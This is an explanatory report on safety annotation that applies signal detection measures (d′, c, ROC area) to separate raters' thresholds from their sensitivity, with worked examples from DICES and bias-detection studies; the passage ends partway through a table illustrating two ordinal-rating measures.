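# Separating rater strictness from rater sensitivity in safety annotation

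## Why groups give different harm ratings to the same content

Safety annotation means judging whether content is harmful, usually to train or test an AI system. Developers hire people to do it, and some now use language models as well. Raters often disagree, partly along demographic lines, with one group flagging more of the same material than another.

Groups of raters differed widely on one conversation from DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a public dataset of chatbot conversations with safety ratings. A person testing the chatbot wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 U.S. raters called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Of the 25 White raters,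 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Age and gender made less difference. Among raters from Generation X or older, 67% called it unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z, and 61% of women did so, compared with 55% of men.

In counts, the racial gap is 9 of 25 against 16 of 23. With groups this small, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the typical gap. They suggest that Black raters' "sensitivity to lynching" comes from generations of racial violence. That seems a reasonable guess about the cause, but "sensitivity" could mean several things here, and the percentages are consistent with all of them.

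### From ratings to labels

Safety annotation uses both crowd workers and trained raters, who do different jobs. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic", and each comment got five ratings. Companies also employ trained raters, who follow a written policy. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two populations separately. Its crowd raters give a personal view on an ordinal scale (one with ordered steps), while its trained raters apply guidelines and answer only safe or unsafe.

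An ordinal scale records more detail than a yes/no label, but its scores are harder to interpret. Some people use only the ends of the scale and others cluster around one or two favourite scores, so the same number can stand for different amounts of perceived harm. Anyone who needs a yes/no label also has to choose a cutoff, which affects how much content counts as toxic. Participants in the study by Kumar and colleagues rated 53% of the material "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% very or extremely toxic. The toxic share is therefore 47% if everything above the lowest step counts as toxic, but 8% if only the top two steps do. Kumar and colleagues set the cutoff at "Moderately toxic" when they computed a comment's average toxicity.

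The instructions matter at least as much as the scale. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks what the rater personally thinks, from prescriptive annotation, which asks the rater to apply someone else's rules. They had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech.

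Röttger and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.20 for raters giving their personal opinion, 0.15 for those given the short definition and 0.78 for those given detailed guidelines. Raw agreement in the opinion group was 74%, but chance alone would give about 67%. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, while the short definition produced no measurable improvement. These figures don't show whether the guidelines changed where raters drew the line or what they noticed in a post.

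A small change to the question can change how much groups differ in their harm ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents a dataset of harm ratings for AI-generated images. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57 when the question was about harm to the rater and 0.53 when it was about harm to other people, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

Projects usually combine several ratings into one label by majority vote. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the assumption behind this method, which is that each comment has one correct label and that enough votes will identify it. On the lynching conversation, the vote of all 104 raters gives "unsafe". The Black raters alone would easily have produced that label, but the White raters alone would not have. Most projects collect only three to five ratings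 per item, which makes the make-up of the pool matter more. If five raters answer like the White raters in DICES, a majority says "unsafe" about 25% of the time, compared with about 83% if they answer like the Black raters. Majority voting therefore widens the gap between the groups from 34 points for individual ratings to 58 points for final labels.

Some disagreements don't reflect real differences between the groups. Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement into differences between raters, problems with the text, unclear task descriptions, and randomness. If a misunderstanding is more common in one group, it will look like a group difference in judgment. This may have happened in DICES, whose raters had to assess the chatbot's last reply. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a simple rule-based model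 to each DICES rater's answers and found that some had marked conversations unsafe because of what the *user* wrote, even when the reply was harmless. Raters who read the task that way would flag the lynching conversation regardless of the chatbot's reply.

### The DICES-350 data

The lynching conversation comes from DICES-350, the smaller of the two parts of DICES and the better one for comparing groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took its 350 conversations, each at most five turns long, from a larger collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable or unsafe. In-house experts judged more than 40% of the conversations benign, so the provocation often failed.

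The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in every combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They dropped 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 raters, 57 were women and 47 were men; 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Almost half were from Generation Z. Excluding raters for giving uniform labels calls for some caution in a study of thresholds, because a person with a very extreme threshold would also give every conversation the same label.

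All 104 raters rated all 350 conversations. This design is rare, and it is valuable because a difference between two groups' flag rates cannot come from one group having rated more harmful conversations. The data of Kumar and colleagues have only five ratings per comment, so an analyst can compare groups across many comments but can learn very little about how they differ on any single one.

The raters answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" on each of 16 safety criteria covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues combined a rater's answers into an overall verdict, which was unsafe if any answer was "Yes", unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe if every answer was "No". Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

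The any-"Yes" rule magnifies small differences between raters. Suppose one rater says "Yes" to each of the 16 criteria 2% of the time and another does so 5% of the time, with each answer independent of the others. The first would rate 28% of conversations unsafe and the second 56%. In practice, answers to overlapping questions are correlated, so the true effect is smaller but in the same direction.

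Trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation. An analyst can use their verdicts as reference labels, the answers treated as correct when scoring raters. This choice affects raters' scores because the experts and the crowd majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd majority said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

### Threshold, sensitivity and perception

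A rating can be split into two stages. Each conversation has a latent harm, which is its unobserved position on a scale from harmless to harmful. The rater forms an impression of that position and then turns the impression into an answer. Mishra and colleagues write these two steps as functions. If item *i* has true severity *V<sub>i</sub>*, then rater *j* perceives *f<sub>j</sub>*(*V<sub>i</sub>*), and a separate response function gives the probability of each score for that perceived severity. A difference between groups' ratings can come from either function.

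Two groups may see the same amount of harm in a chatbot's reply but rate it differently because one has a lower threshold for answering "unsafe". That group will also flag more of the borderline material elsewhere in the dataset, including some that is harmless.

Another possible explanation is that the groups differ in sensitivity, which is how well their ratings separate more harmful from less harmful content. A group that knows a subject well may flag harmful replies that others miss, without flagging more harmless ones. Low sensitivity can also raise a group's flag rate. If most conversations in a set are harmless, raters who can't tell which ones are harmful will produce many false alarms.

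The remaining possibility is a perceptual shift, where one group sees more harm in the content itself. The shift may apply to all content or only to some kinds, such as conversations about racial violence. This is perhaps the most natural reading of the lynching example, but it is only an interpretation.

Published findings often fit more than one of these explanations. Kumar and colleagues estimated that identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of rating a comment toxic by 1.64, other factors held constant. Someone with a 40% chance of calling a comment toxic would move to about 52%. For people who regularly witness others being targeted, the odds were multiplied by 0.78, and the researchers suggest desensitisation as a possible reason. But desensitisation could mean that these people no longer see much harm in an insult, or that they still see the harm but no longer think it worth flagging.

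The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Two groups rate the same 100 conversations, 50 labeled harmful and 50 labeled harmless in the reference set. Group A flags 40 and Group B flags 55. Each row after the first shows one way Group B could have reached 55.

| | Harmful, flagged (of 50) | Harmless, flagged (of 50) | All flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
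| Group B has a lower threshold | 38 | 17 | 55 |
| Group B has higher sensitivity | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Group B sees more harm in everything | 38 | 17 | 55 |

The flag rates alone, 40% and 55%, are not enough to choose between the rows. Counting flags separately for harmful and harmless conversations can identify higher sensitivity, but it can't distinguish a lower threshold from a general perceptual shift, because those two rows match in every column. Real groups can also differ in several of these ways at once.

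A reward model is trained on human judgments to score outputs, and its scores are used to train another model. If one group of raters flags more outputs because its threshold for harm is lower, a developer can correct for that and lose little information, but if the group sees harm that others miss, the same correction removes information about which outputs are harmful.

### What "strict", "severe" and "sensitive" mean

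The literature uses these words in ways that contradict ordinary English and one another. The worst case is "severity". In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), a rater with *higher* severity is *less* likely to label a comment as hate speech. The term belongs to the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates the hatefulness of comments and the habits of raters together. This usage comes from exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. On a scale where higher marks mean more hateful, a low mark treats the comment leniently. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) keeps the convention when it applies the model to language models acting as raters.

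Other descriptions of the same hate speech corpus use different terms. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) call the quantity the model estimates for each annotator "labeling strictness". An appendix to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses "comment severity", "rater leniency" and "annotator severity bias" within a few lines. Mishra and colleagues use "severity" to describe the violation, not the rater's habits.

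"Sensitivity" is used in at least three senses. In the 2022 paper on annotator identity, it means a greater likelihood of assigning a label, so a more sensitive annotator calls more comments hateful. The paper concedes that the word invites talk of "overly sensitive annotators". *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety ratings, raises the possibility of "higher sensitivity to harm" among women, and among annotators who are not White, for the kinds of image in which their own group appeared more often. That sounds more like a shift in perception limited to some content. In signal detection analysis, a method from psychology for scoring yes/no judgments, sensitivity means the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart, so a person who flags everything has no sensitivity.

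From here on, a strict rater is one with a low threshold for flagging. "Sensitivity" has its signal detection meaning, not the everyday sense of being easily offended. A perceptual shift means that a rater or group sees more or less harm in the content. This report uses "severity" to describe raters only when naming the Rasch model's rater severity parameter. The sign of that parameter varies between papers, and in the hate speech work a high value means fewer flags.

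## Scoring raters against a reference label with signal detection analysis

In signal detection analysis, an analyst compares a rater's flags with reference labels to measure the rater's sensitivity and threshold. The method dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when researchers used it to study how well radar operators could tell enemy signals from static. An operator could miss a signal because it looked like static, or because he reported only what he was sure of. In safety annotation, unsafe items correspond to the signal and safe items to the static. Both measures depend on whose judgments are used as the reference labels.

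### From flags to *d′* and *c*

The analyst needs a set of items that the reference labels divide into unsafe and safe, and every group should rate the same items. A rater's hit rate *H* is the share of unsafe items that the rater flags, and their false-alarm rate *F* is the share of safe items that they flag.

The theory assumes that each item produces some amount of perceived harm. For safe items, these amounts follow a bell curve. For unsafe items they follow a second bell curve, further to the right. In the standard version both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between their centres is *d′* ("d-prime"), the measure of sensitivity. The rater flags any item whose perceived harm exceeds a threshold, *c*, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

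*H* = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*).

Solving for the two unknowns gives

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2,

where *z* is the inverse of Φ and turns a rate into a number of standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models act. A *d′* of 0 means that the rater flags safe and unsafe items equally often. A positive *c* means a high threshold and few flags, and a strict rater has a negative *c*.

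Suppose three groups rate a set in which half the items are unsafe. Group A flags 80% of the unsafe items and 30% of the safe ones. The corresponding *z* values are 0.84 and −0.52, so *d′* is 1.37 and *c* is −0.16. The table gives the results for all three groups.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | All items flagged | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 55% | 75% |
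| Group B | 63.4% | 15.3% | 1.37 | 0.34 | 39% | 74% |
| Group C | 50% | 28.7% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 39% | 61% |

Groups A and B are equally good at telling unsafe items from safe ones. B flags fewer items because its threshold is half a standard deviation higher. Groups B and C both flag 39% of items, so comparing flag rates would show no difference between them. But C misses 13 more of every 100 unsafe items than B does, and wrongly flags 13 more of every 100 safe items.

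Scoring raters by how often they agree with the reference mixes their sensitivity with their threshold, in proportions that depend on how many items are unsafe. In the table, A and B agree with the reference almost equally often. If the raters stayed the same but only 10% of the items were unsafe, A would agree on 71%, B on 83% and C on 69%, so A would look much like C, whose sensitivity is far lower. If 90% were unsafe, A would agree on 79% and B on 66%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) similarly notes that in assessing damaged buildings, a low threshold can raise accuracy when most cases are positive, even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse. In an extreme case from *A missed opportunity* (Merritt, 2026), 98% of bags at an airport are harmless, so a screener who never flags a bag is right 98% of the time.

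The threshold also has an interpretation in terms of costs. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes an approach developed at a large technology company, asks what relative cost of the two errors would make a labeler's threshold the best one. In the notation used here, if a share *p* of items is unsafe, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm is

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × exp(−*c* × *d′*).

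With *p* at one half, Group A rates as if a miss were 1.24 times as bad as a false alarm, and Group B as if a false alarm were 1.6 times as bad as a miss. This reading assumes that raters know how common unsafe items are and choose their thresholds to minimise the total harm from their errors. Few annotators can do that, so the ratio is better treated as a description of their behaviour than as evidence of their values. A low *c* can also come from a general perceptual shift.

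### Choosing the items

A set without clearly safe items provides no false-alarm rate, and the hit rate alone can't determine both a rater's sensitivity and their threshold. A rater who flags 80% of unsafe items might have a *d′* of 1.68 and a neutral threshold, or might have no sensitivity and flag 80% of everything. Safety datasets are at risk of this problem because their makers often look for unsafe content. DICES-350 doesn't have this problem because many of its conversations are benign.

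Merritt finds similar gaps in psychological research on prejudice. In a 2018 study, each therapist watched a single video with either three racial microaggressions (subtle slights) or none. With only one video per person, we can't tell whether a therapist who reported a microaggression had noticed something or tended to say yes. In a 2024 study, participants rated five vignettes, four of which contained microaggressions, so someone who called all five biased would have seemed excellent at detecting bias.

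The safe items should resemble the unsafe ones in everything except harm. Merritt warns that if every prejudiced scenario is unpleasant and every other scenario is pleasant, *d′* will measure the ability to tell unpleasant from pleasant. Similarly, if all the unsafe conversations in a chatbot dataset mentioned race and all the safe ones were about cooking, a rater could earn a high *d′* by flagging every mention of race.

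*Fairness On The Ground* points out that obviously safe posts, such as "Happy birthday!", lower false-alarm rates while revealing nothing about a labeler's judgment, because no labeler would call them bullying. Suppose an analyst replaced half of the safe items in the example with ones that nobody flags. Group A's false-alarm rate would fall from 30% to 15%, its *d′* would rise from 1.37 to 1.88, and its *c* would move from −0.16 to 0.10. The same raters would appear to have a high threshold instead of a low one. The values of *d′* and *c* therefore depend on the set of items, and an analyst can't compare them across datasets. *Fairness On The Ground* also acknowledges that the two-curve model fits badly when a dataset mixes obviously safe, obviously unsafe and ambiguous items.

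### Extreme rates and intervals

The formulas don't give finite values when a rater flags all or none of the items in a class, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. A common fix replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of items in that class. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses this correction for people judging whether images show hazards. Another common method adds 0.5 to each rater's number of flags in each class and 1 to the number of items in that class, even when no rate is 0 or 1.

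Corrections can introduce error when the classes differ in size. If a rater flags everything in a set of 20 unsafe and 80 safe items, the first correction gives a hit rate of 0.975 and a false-alarm rate of 0.994, so *d′* is −0.54. The rater appears to see more harm in safe items than in unsafe ones, although the rater treated them all alike. Using balanced classes or fitting one statistical model to all raters together avoids this error.

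Estimates for individual raters are noisy. Merritt suggests 10 to 20 items of each kind as a rule of thumb. For a rater like those in Group A, 20 unsafe and 20 safe items give a 95% interval on *d′* of roughly 0.5 to 2.2, which covers everything from poor to very good discrimination. With 50 of each kind, the interval still runs from about 0.8 to 1.9. Merritt's numbers may be enough for comparing the averages of large groups, but they are too small for judging one annotator. (Readers who learn the method from Merritt's article should recompute its worked tables. One of them gives the *z* value of a 55% hit rate as 0.76, when it is 0.13.)

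Combining all of a group's flags into one hit rate and one false-alarm rate reduces the noise but biases *d′* downwards. If two raters both have a *d′* of 2, but one has a *c* of −1 and the other a *c* of 1, their average hit rate is 74% and their average false-alarm rate is 26%, which give a *d′* of only 1.28. A group whose members disagree about the threshold will therefore look less sensitive than one whose members agree, even if all the individuals are equally sensitive.

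A better approach estimates *d′* and *c* for each rater and then compares the group averages. To put an interval on the difference, the analyst can draw new samples of raters and items from the data with replacement, recompute the difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. The same comparison can be written as a regression. Let *x* be ½ for unsafe items and −½ for safe ones. Then

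*z*(probability of a flag) = −*c* + *d′* × *x*.

Adding a term for group membership gives the difference in *c* with its sign reversed, and adding the product of group and *x* gives the difference in *d′*, each with its own interval. The model should also let individual raters vary around their group's average and let some items attract more flags than others. Without those terms, it treats thousands of ratings from a few dozen people as independent, which makes the intervals much too narrow.

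### Ratings on more than two steps

With ordinal ratings, the analyst can treat each step as a cutoff, first counting only the top score as a flag, then the top two scores, and so on. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting the first against the second produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A seven-point scale gives six points on the curve, and a yes/no question gives one.

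Data from König and Heine's *Learning to detect sexism* (2023) show how this works. They randomly assigned 73 people to watch a video about subtle sexism, overt sexism or, as a control, conspiracy theories. Everyone then rated how sexist 12 statements were, from 1 to 7. Expert raters had classed six of the statements as sexist and six as not sexist. The published frequencies are enough to compute a *d′* at each cutoff for the control group and the group that learned about subtle sexism.

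| Scores counted as "sexist" | Control: hits | Control: false alarms | Control: *d′* | Subtle sexism: hits | Subtle sexism: false alarms | Subtle sexism: *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 23% | 6% | 0.84 | 42% | 12% | 0.97 |
| 6–7 | 43% | 17% | 0.76 | 72% | 25% | 1.27 |
| 5–7 | 66% | 30% | 0.92 | 88% | 40% | 1.43 |
| 4–7 | 70% | 35% | 0.90 | 95% | 44% | 1.79 |
| 3–7 | 79% | 45% | 0.93 | 96% | 58% | 1.50 |
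| 2–7 | 89% | 58% | 1.03 | 98% | 75% | 1.40 |

People who watched the subtle sexism video gave higher ratings to both kinds of statement, so their thresholds seem to have fallen. It is less clear whether their sensitivity rose, because the gap in *d′* between the groups depends on the cutoff. The gap is 0.13 if only a rating of 7 counts as "sexist" and 0.89 if any rating of 4 or higher does.

Some of this variation is noise, but *d′* also changes with the cutoff whenever the two bell curves have different widths. If perceived harm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for safe items, and a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ* for unsafe ones, then

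*z*(*H*) = [*μ* + *z*(*F*)]/*σ*.

Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) should give a straight line with a slope of 1/*σ*, so an ordinal scale lets the analyst check the equal-width assumption, which a single yes/no question can't do. Suppose *μ* and *σ* are both 1.5 and two groups differ only in threshold. The standard formula would give a *d′* of 1.17 for the group with 30% false alarms and 1.43 for the group with 10%. An analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the more reluctant group was better at recognising harm.

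The area under the ROC curve can be computed without choosing a cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When the two curves have equal widths, the area equals Φ(*d′*/√2), which is 0.83 for Groups A and B and 0.65 for Group C. In the sexism data, the pooled ratings give an area of 0.80 for the subtle sexism group and 0.73 for the control group.

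König and Heine concluded that the subtle sexism video did not make people more accurate overall, because viewers claimed sexism more often whether or not it was present. The table suggests that sensitivity may also have risen, but the study was too small to settle this. At the cutoff of 5, a rough 95% interval on the difference in *d′* runs from 0.06 to 0.95 if all 588 ratings from these two groups are treated as independent. They were not independent, and accounting for repeated ratings by the same people and of the same 12 statements would widen the interval.

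### An old proposal, rarely tested

In 1998 the psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Janet Swim used signal detection theory, which separates strictness from sensitivity, to explain why some people see prejudice in an ambiguous event and others don't. According to Merritt, almost 300 works have cited their chapter, but mostly for its theoretical points. Merritt knew of no study that had used the method to analyse whether people interpret ambiguous situations as prejudiced.

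Without a reference label, average ratings can't distinguish between rival explanations of group differences. Several studies have found that Americans of colour perceive racial prejudice more often than White Americans do. Merritt describes two possible reasons. People of colour may have learned to recognise subtle prejudice because they need to, or White Americans may demand stronger evidence before they call something prejudice. Both would lead to higher average ratings among people of colour, but the first would produce a difference in sensitivity (*d′*) and the second a difference in strictness (*c*).

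*The Marley Hypothesis* (2013) came close to testing this. It proposed that White Americans perceive less racism partly because they know less about past racism. White students from a midwestern university and Black students from two historically Black universities completed surveys on historical knowledge and perceived racism. The White students were worse at telling historical facts from invented ones, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in perceived racism. But the signal detection analysis covered only historical knowledge, so the perception ratings still mixed sensitivity with threshold.

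The explanation also failed to replicate. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* reports two further studies, in a different region and institution, in which the difference in historical knowledge was far smaller and not statistically significant. It therefore could not explain the gap in perceived racism. The region and the type of institution may have mattered, but the original result is weak evidence that historical knowledge causes the gap.

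### The Bias Detection Task

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with enough cases of both kinds to estimate *d′* and *c*. In its Bias Detection Task, participants review a company's decisions about pay raises. They first practise predicting a panel's decisions from employees' scores on three criteria, until they get 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions right. The unstated rule is that employees deserve a raise if their average score is above 3.5. Participants then learn that people have complained about bias, and they review 256 further decisions, each shown with the employee's name and portrait, and flag any that might be biased.

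A decision that breaks the rule counts as a signal, and one that follows it counts as noise. The researchers therefore know the right answer for every case, which is not possible with any safety dataset. They made the task hard by using only employees whose average scores were close to the cutoff.

Study 1 had 247 participants. The panel denied raises to half of the women who deserved them and granted raises to half of the men who didn't. Participants told the cases apart fairly well (average *d′* = 1.66) and leaned slightly towards not flagging (average *c* = 0.15). Harm lowered the threshold substantially, with *c* 0.52 lower when the panel had denied a raise than when it had granted one (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). At the average *d′*, that difference raises hits from about 66% to 83% and false alarms from about 11% to 24%. Harm's effect on sensitivity was close to zero.

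Participants also had a lower threshold for cases that fit the usual picture of gender discrimination, in which a woman is refused a raise or a man gets one. This effect was smaller, at 0.10. It could have come from stereotypes participants already held or from what they noticed during the task, since the panel did treat women worse.

Study 2 separated these possibilities with 487 participants. Of these, 245 saw a panel that favoured men, as before, and the other 242 saw one that favoured women. The effect should have reversed in the second group if people had relied only on the decisions in front of them, and stayed the same if they had relied only on stereotypes. Instead it shrank to almost nothing, which suggests that both played a part. Study 3, with another 487 people and a panel with no gender bias, found an effect of 0.035, between the two results of Study 2.

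Study 3 used every combination of gender, merit and decision, so it could also test whether the stereotype changed sensitivity. It found no sign that it did (estimate −0.005, interval −0.040 to 0.031). Harm raised sensitivity slightly, by 0.07. Across the first three studies combined, the increase was 0.04, a small fraction of harm's effect on the threshold.

In Study 4, 240 people reviewed decisions that placed employees in one of two equally respected departments, so neither outcome was worse. The panel's decision no longer affected the threshold. The stereotype's effect also fell to a level indistinguishable from zero, although the panel's errors still depended on gender in the same way.

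In Study 5, the researchers looked for the source of the effects. Someone who flags a decision as biased first works out what the fair decision would have been, then judges why the panel decided otherwise. The 243 participants did only the first step, deciding who should get a raise without seeing a panel decision. The researchers assigned a hidden panel decision to each case and counted a mismatch with the participant's decision as a flag, which put the results on the same scale as in the other studies.

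The effect of harm remained, at 0.29. People tended to grant raises when in doubt, so a panel's refusal would conflict with their own judgment more often than its approval would. The stereotype effect almost vanished, which suggests that it arises in the second step, where people judge the reason for an unfair decision. Jakob and colleagues therefore attribute the effect of harm to people's standard of fairness and the effect of the stereotype to how people explain unfair decisions.

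The conclusion about harm is the less secure of the two. The comparison group, from Study 2, had a harm effect of 0.24, and the interval on the difference between the groups runs from −0.26 to 0.16, so up to two thirds of the original effect could still come from the second step. The comparison also assumes that people work out the fair decision the same way whether or not they are looking for bias, an assumption the researchers treat with caution.

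The results for men and women are a reason for caution when comparing groups of annotators. Men had the higher *d′* in all five studies, by 0.22 in the first, although vigilance or experience might be expected to make women better at detecting gender discrimination. Women had a slightly lower threshold across the first three studies, by 0.05. The men's advantage persisted when the panel favoured women and when there was no panel, which counts against the idea that the threat of discrimination distracted women. Men also responded slightly faster, so their advantage did not come from working more slowly and carefully.

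Jakob and colleagues think recruitment is a likely explanation. In Study 1, 39.5% of women abandoned the experiment, compared with 23.8% of men, so the women and men who finished may have differed in more than gender. Another possibility is a difference in visuospatial skill, because the task displayed scores as positions on a scale. Annotation projects also rely on people who choose to take part and stay to the end. A gap in *d′* between two groups of annotators may therefore be weak evidence about the populations they come from.

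### Signal detection and safety ratings

A short literature search found no study that reports *d′* and *c* for groups of human raters on toxicity or safety data, though one may exist. The closest match is *Fairness On The Ground*, which proposes scoring human labelers of bullying posts against the judgments of policy experts. Its method compares the thresholds that labelers apply to posts by different groups of authors, not the thresholds of different groups of labelers. The paper gives no results for these thresholds.

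*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares several toxicity labelers with crowd labels on Civil Comments, a large collection of comments from news sites. One hate speech classifier flagged 16% of the toxic comments and 5.8% of the others. These rates give a *d′* of 0.58 and a *c* of 1.28. The classifier flagged few comments and separated toxic from non-toxic comments poorly, although a classifier built to find hate speech would naturally miss other kinds of toxicity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the distinction between bias and sensitivity to how language models respond to harmful requests, not to how people rate content.

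DICES-350 contains the data for a study of human raters, including expert verdicts that can serve as reference labels. Each rater judged 350 conversations, so differences between raters would add more uncertainty than noise in each rater's score. If thresholds within each group had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval on the difference in average *c* between the 25 White and 23 Black raters would extend about 0.3 either way. The study could then detect a gap as large as the one between Groups A and B, but not a gap half that size.

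## Choosing whose judgment counts as correct

A signal detection study of DICES-350 would have to choose between the experts' labels and the crowd majority's, which often disagree. Every measure of sensitivity requires a similar choice. Both *d′* and the area under the ROC curve depend on how well a rater's answers match someone else's labels, so a rater who recognises a harm that those labels miss will appear to make a false alarm.

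Changing the reference can change which of two groups appears more sensitive. Suppose two groups rate 100 images, of which 20 are plainly harmful, 20 contain a subtle stereotype and 60 are harmless. Both groups flag 16 of the plainly harmful images and 6 of the harmless ones, but Group D flags 14 of the stereotypes and Group E only 4. The stereotypes are unsafe under a written policy, but most of the crowd considers them safe.

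| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group D, scored against the policy | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Group E, scored against the policy | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Group D, scored against the crowd | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Group E, scored against the crowd | 80% | 12.5% | 1.99 | 0.15 |

Group D is more sensitive than Group E by the policy's standard but less sensitive by the crowd's, although the raters' answers are unchanged. Group D's threshold also seems to move, from somewhat high by the policy's standard to slightly low by the crowd's.

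### Four possible references

Röttger and colleagues showed experimentally that trained raters who apply written guidelines can provide a consistent reference. But a crowd rater who gives a personal opinion may understand the policy and disagree with it, and that disagreement will appear in the analysis as low sensitivity.

Domain experts may know about consequences that a policy does not cover and crowd raters have not considered. But they are expensive, so a project often has only two or three, and their professional views may differ.

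Judging each rater against the rest of the crowd is cheap and requires no guidelines. It works well only if most people recognise the harm in question. The reference labels also depend on recruitment, because a different pool of raters would produce different ones.

An analyst can also compare raters with their own group, which shows whether the group has a shared view. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement inside a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. In DICES-350 this ratio was 1.26 for White men and 1.13 for Black women, who agreed more with their own group than with outsiders, and 0.54 for Asian women, who agreed less. There were only nine White men, and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute their cohesion to a preference for "safe" over "unsafe" of nearly three to one. Raters can therefore score well against their own group's labels because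 they share a threshold. They may also share a blind spot, which an analyst can't detect from their labels alone.

### Two measures for ratings from 0 to 4

Mishra and colleagues (2026) scored groups against both a guideline reference and a crowd reference. Their model gives each rater a separate perception function. It assumes that higher perceived severity never makes a high score less likely, but it doesn't require raters' perceived severities to share a common scale.

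Nobody can observe true severity, so a yes/no label has to stand in for it. Mishra and colleagues use the individual safe/unsafe answers of trained raters as the guideline reference. As the crowd reference, they use the individual scores of all crowd raters outside the group under evaluation, so that the group's members aren't scored against their own answers. They convert the crowd scores to yes/no labels at each of four cutoffs (1 or higher, 2 or higher, and so on) and average the results.

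Monotonic precision area (MPA) measures whether each step up a rater's scale makes it more likely that the reference says "unsafe". It starts from the precision of each score *s*, which is the share of items given exactly that score that the reference calls unsafe. The next step compares this precision with the highest precision reached at lower scores:

*Y*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i*=0…*s*−1</sub> [Precision(*s*) − max<sub>*j*≤*i*</sub> Precision(*j*)].

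The MPA is the sum of *Y* over all scores, divided by the largest possible sum, which is 6 on a five-point scale. A negative sum counts as 0.

Weighted recall area (WRA) measures how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. For each score, the analyst multiplies the share of unsafe items that received it by the share of safe items that received a lower score, then adds the products. In the invented example below, a rater scores 40 unsafe and 60 safe items.

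| Score | Unsafe items | Safe items | Precision | *Y* | Safe items scored lower | Contribution to WRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 57% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 73% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 93% | 0.37 |

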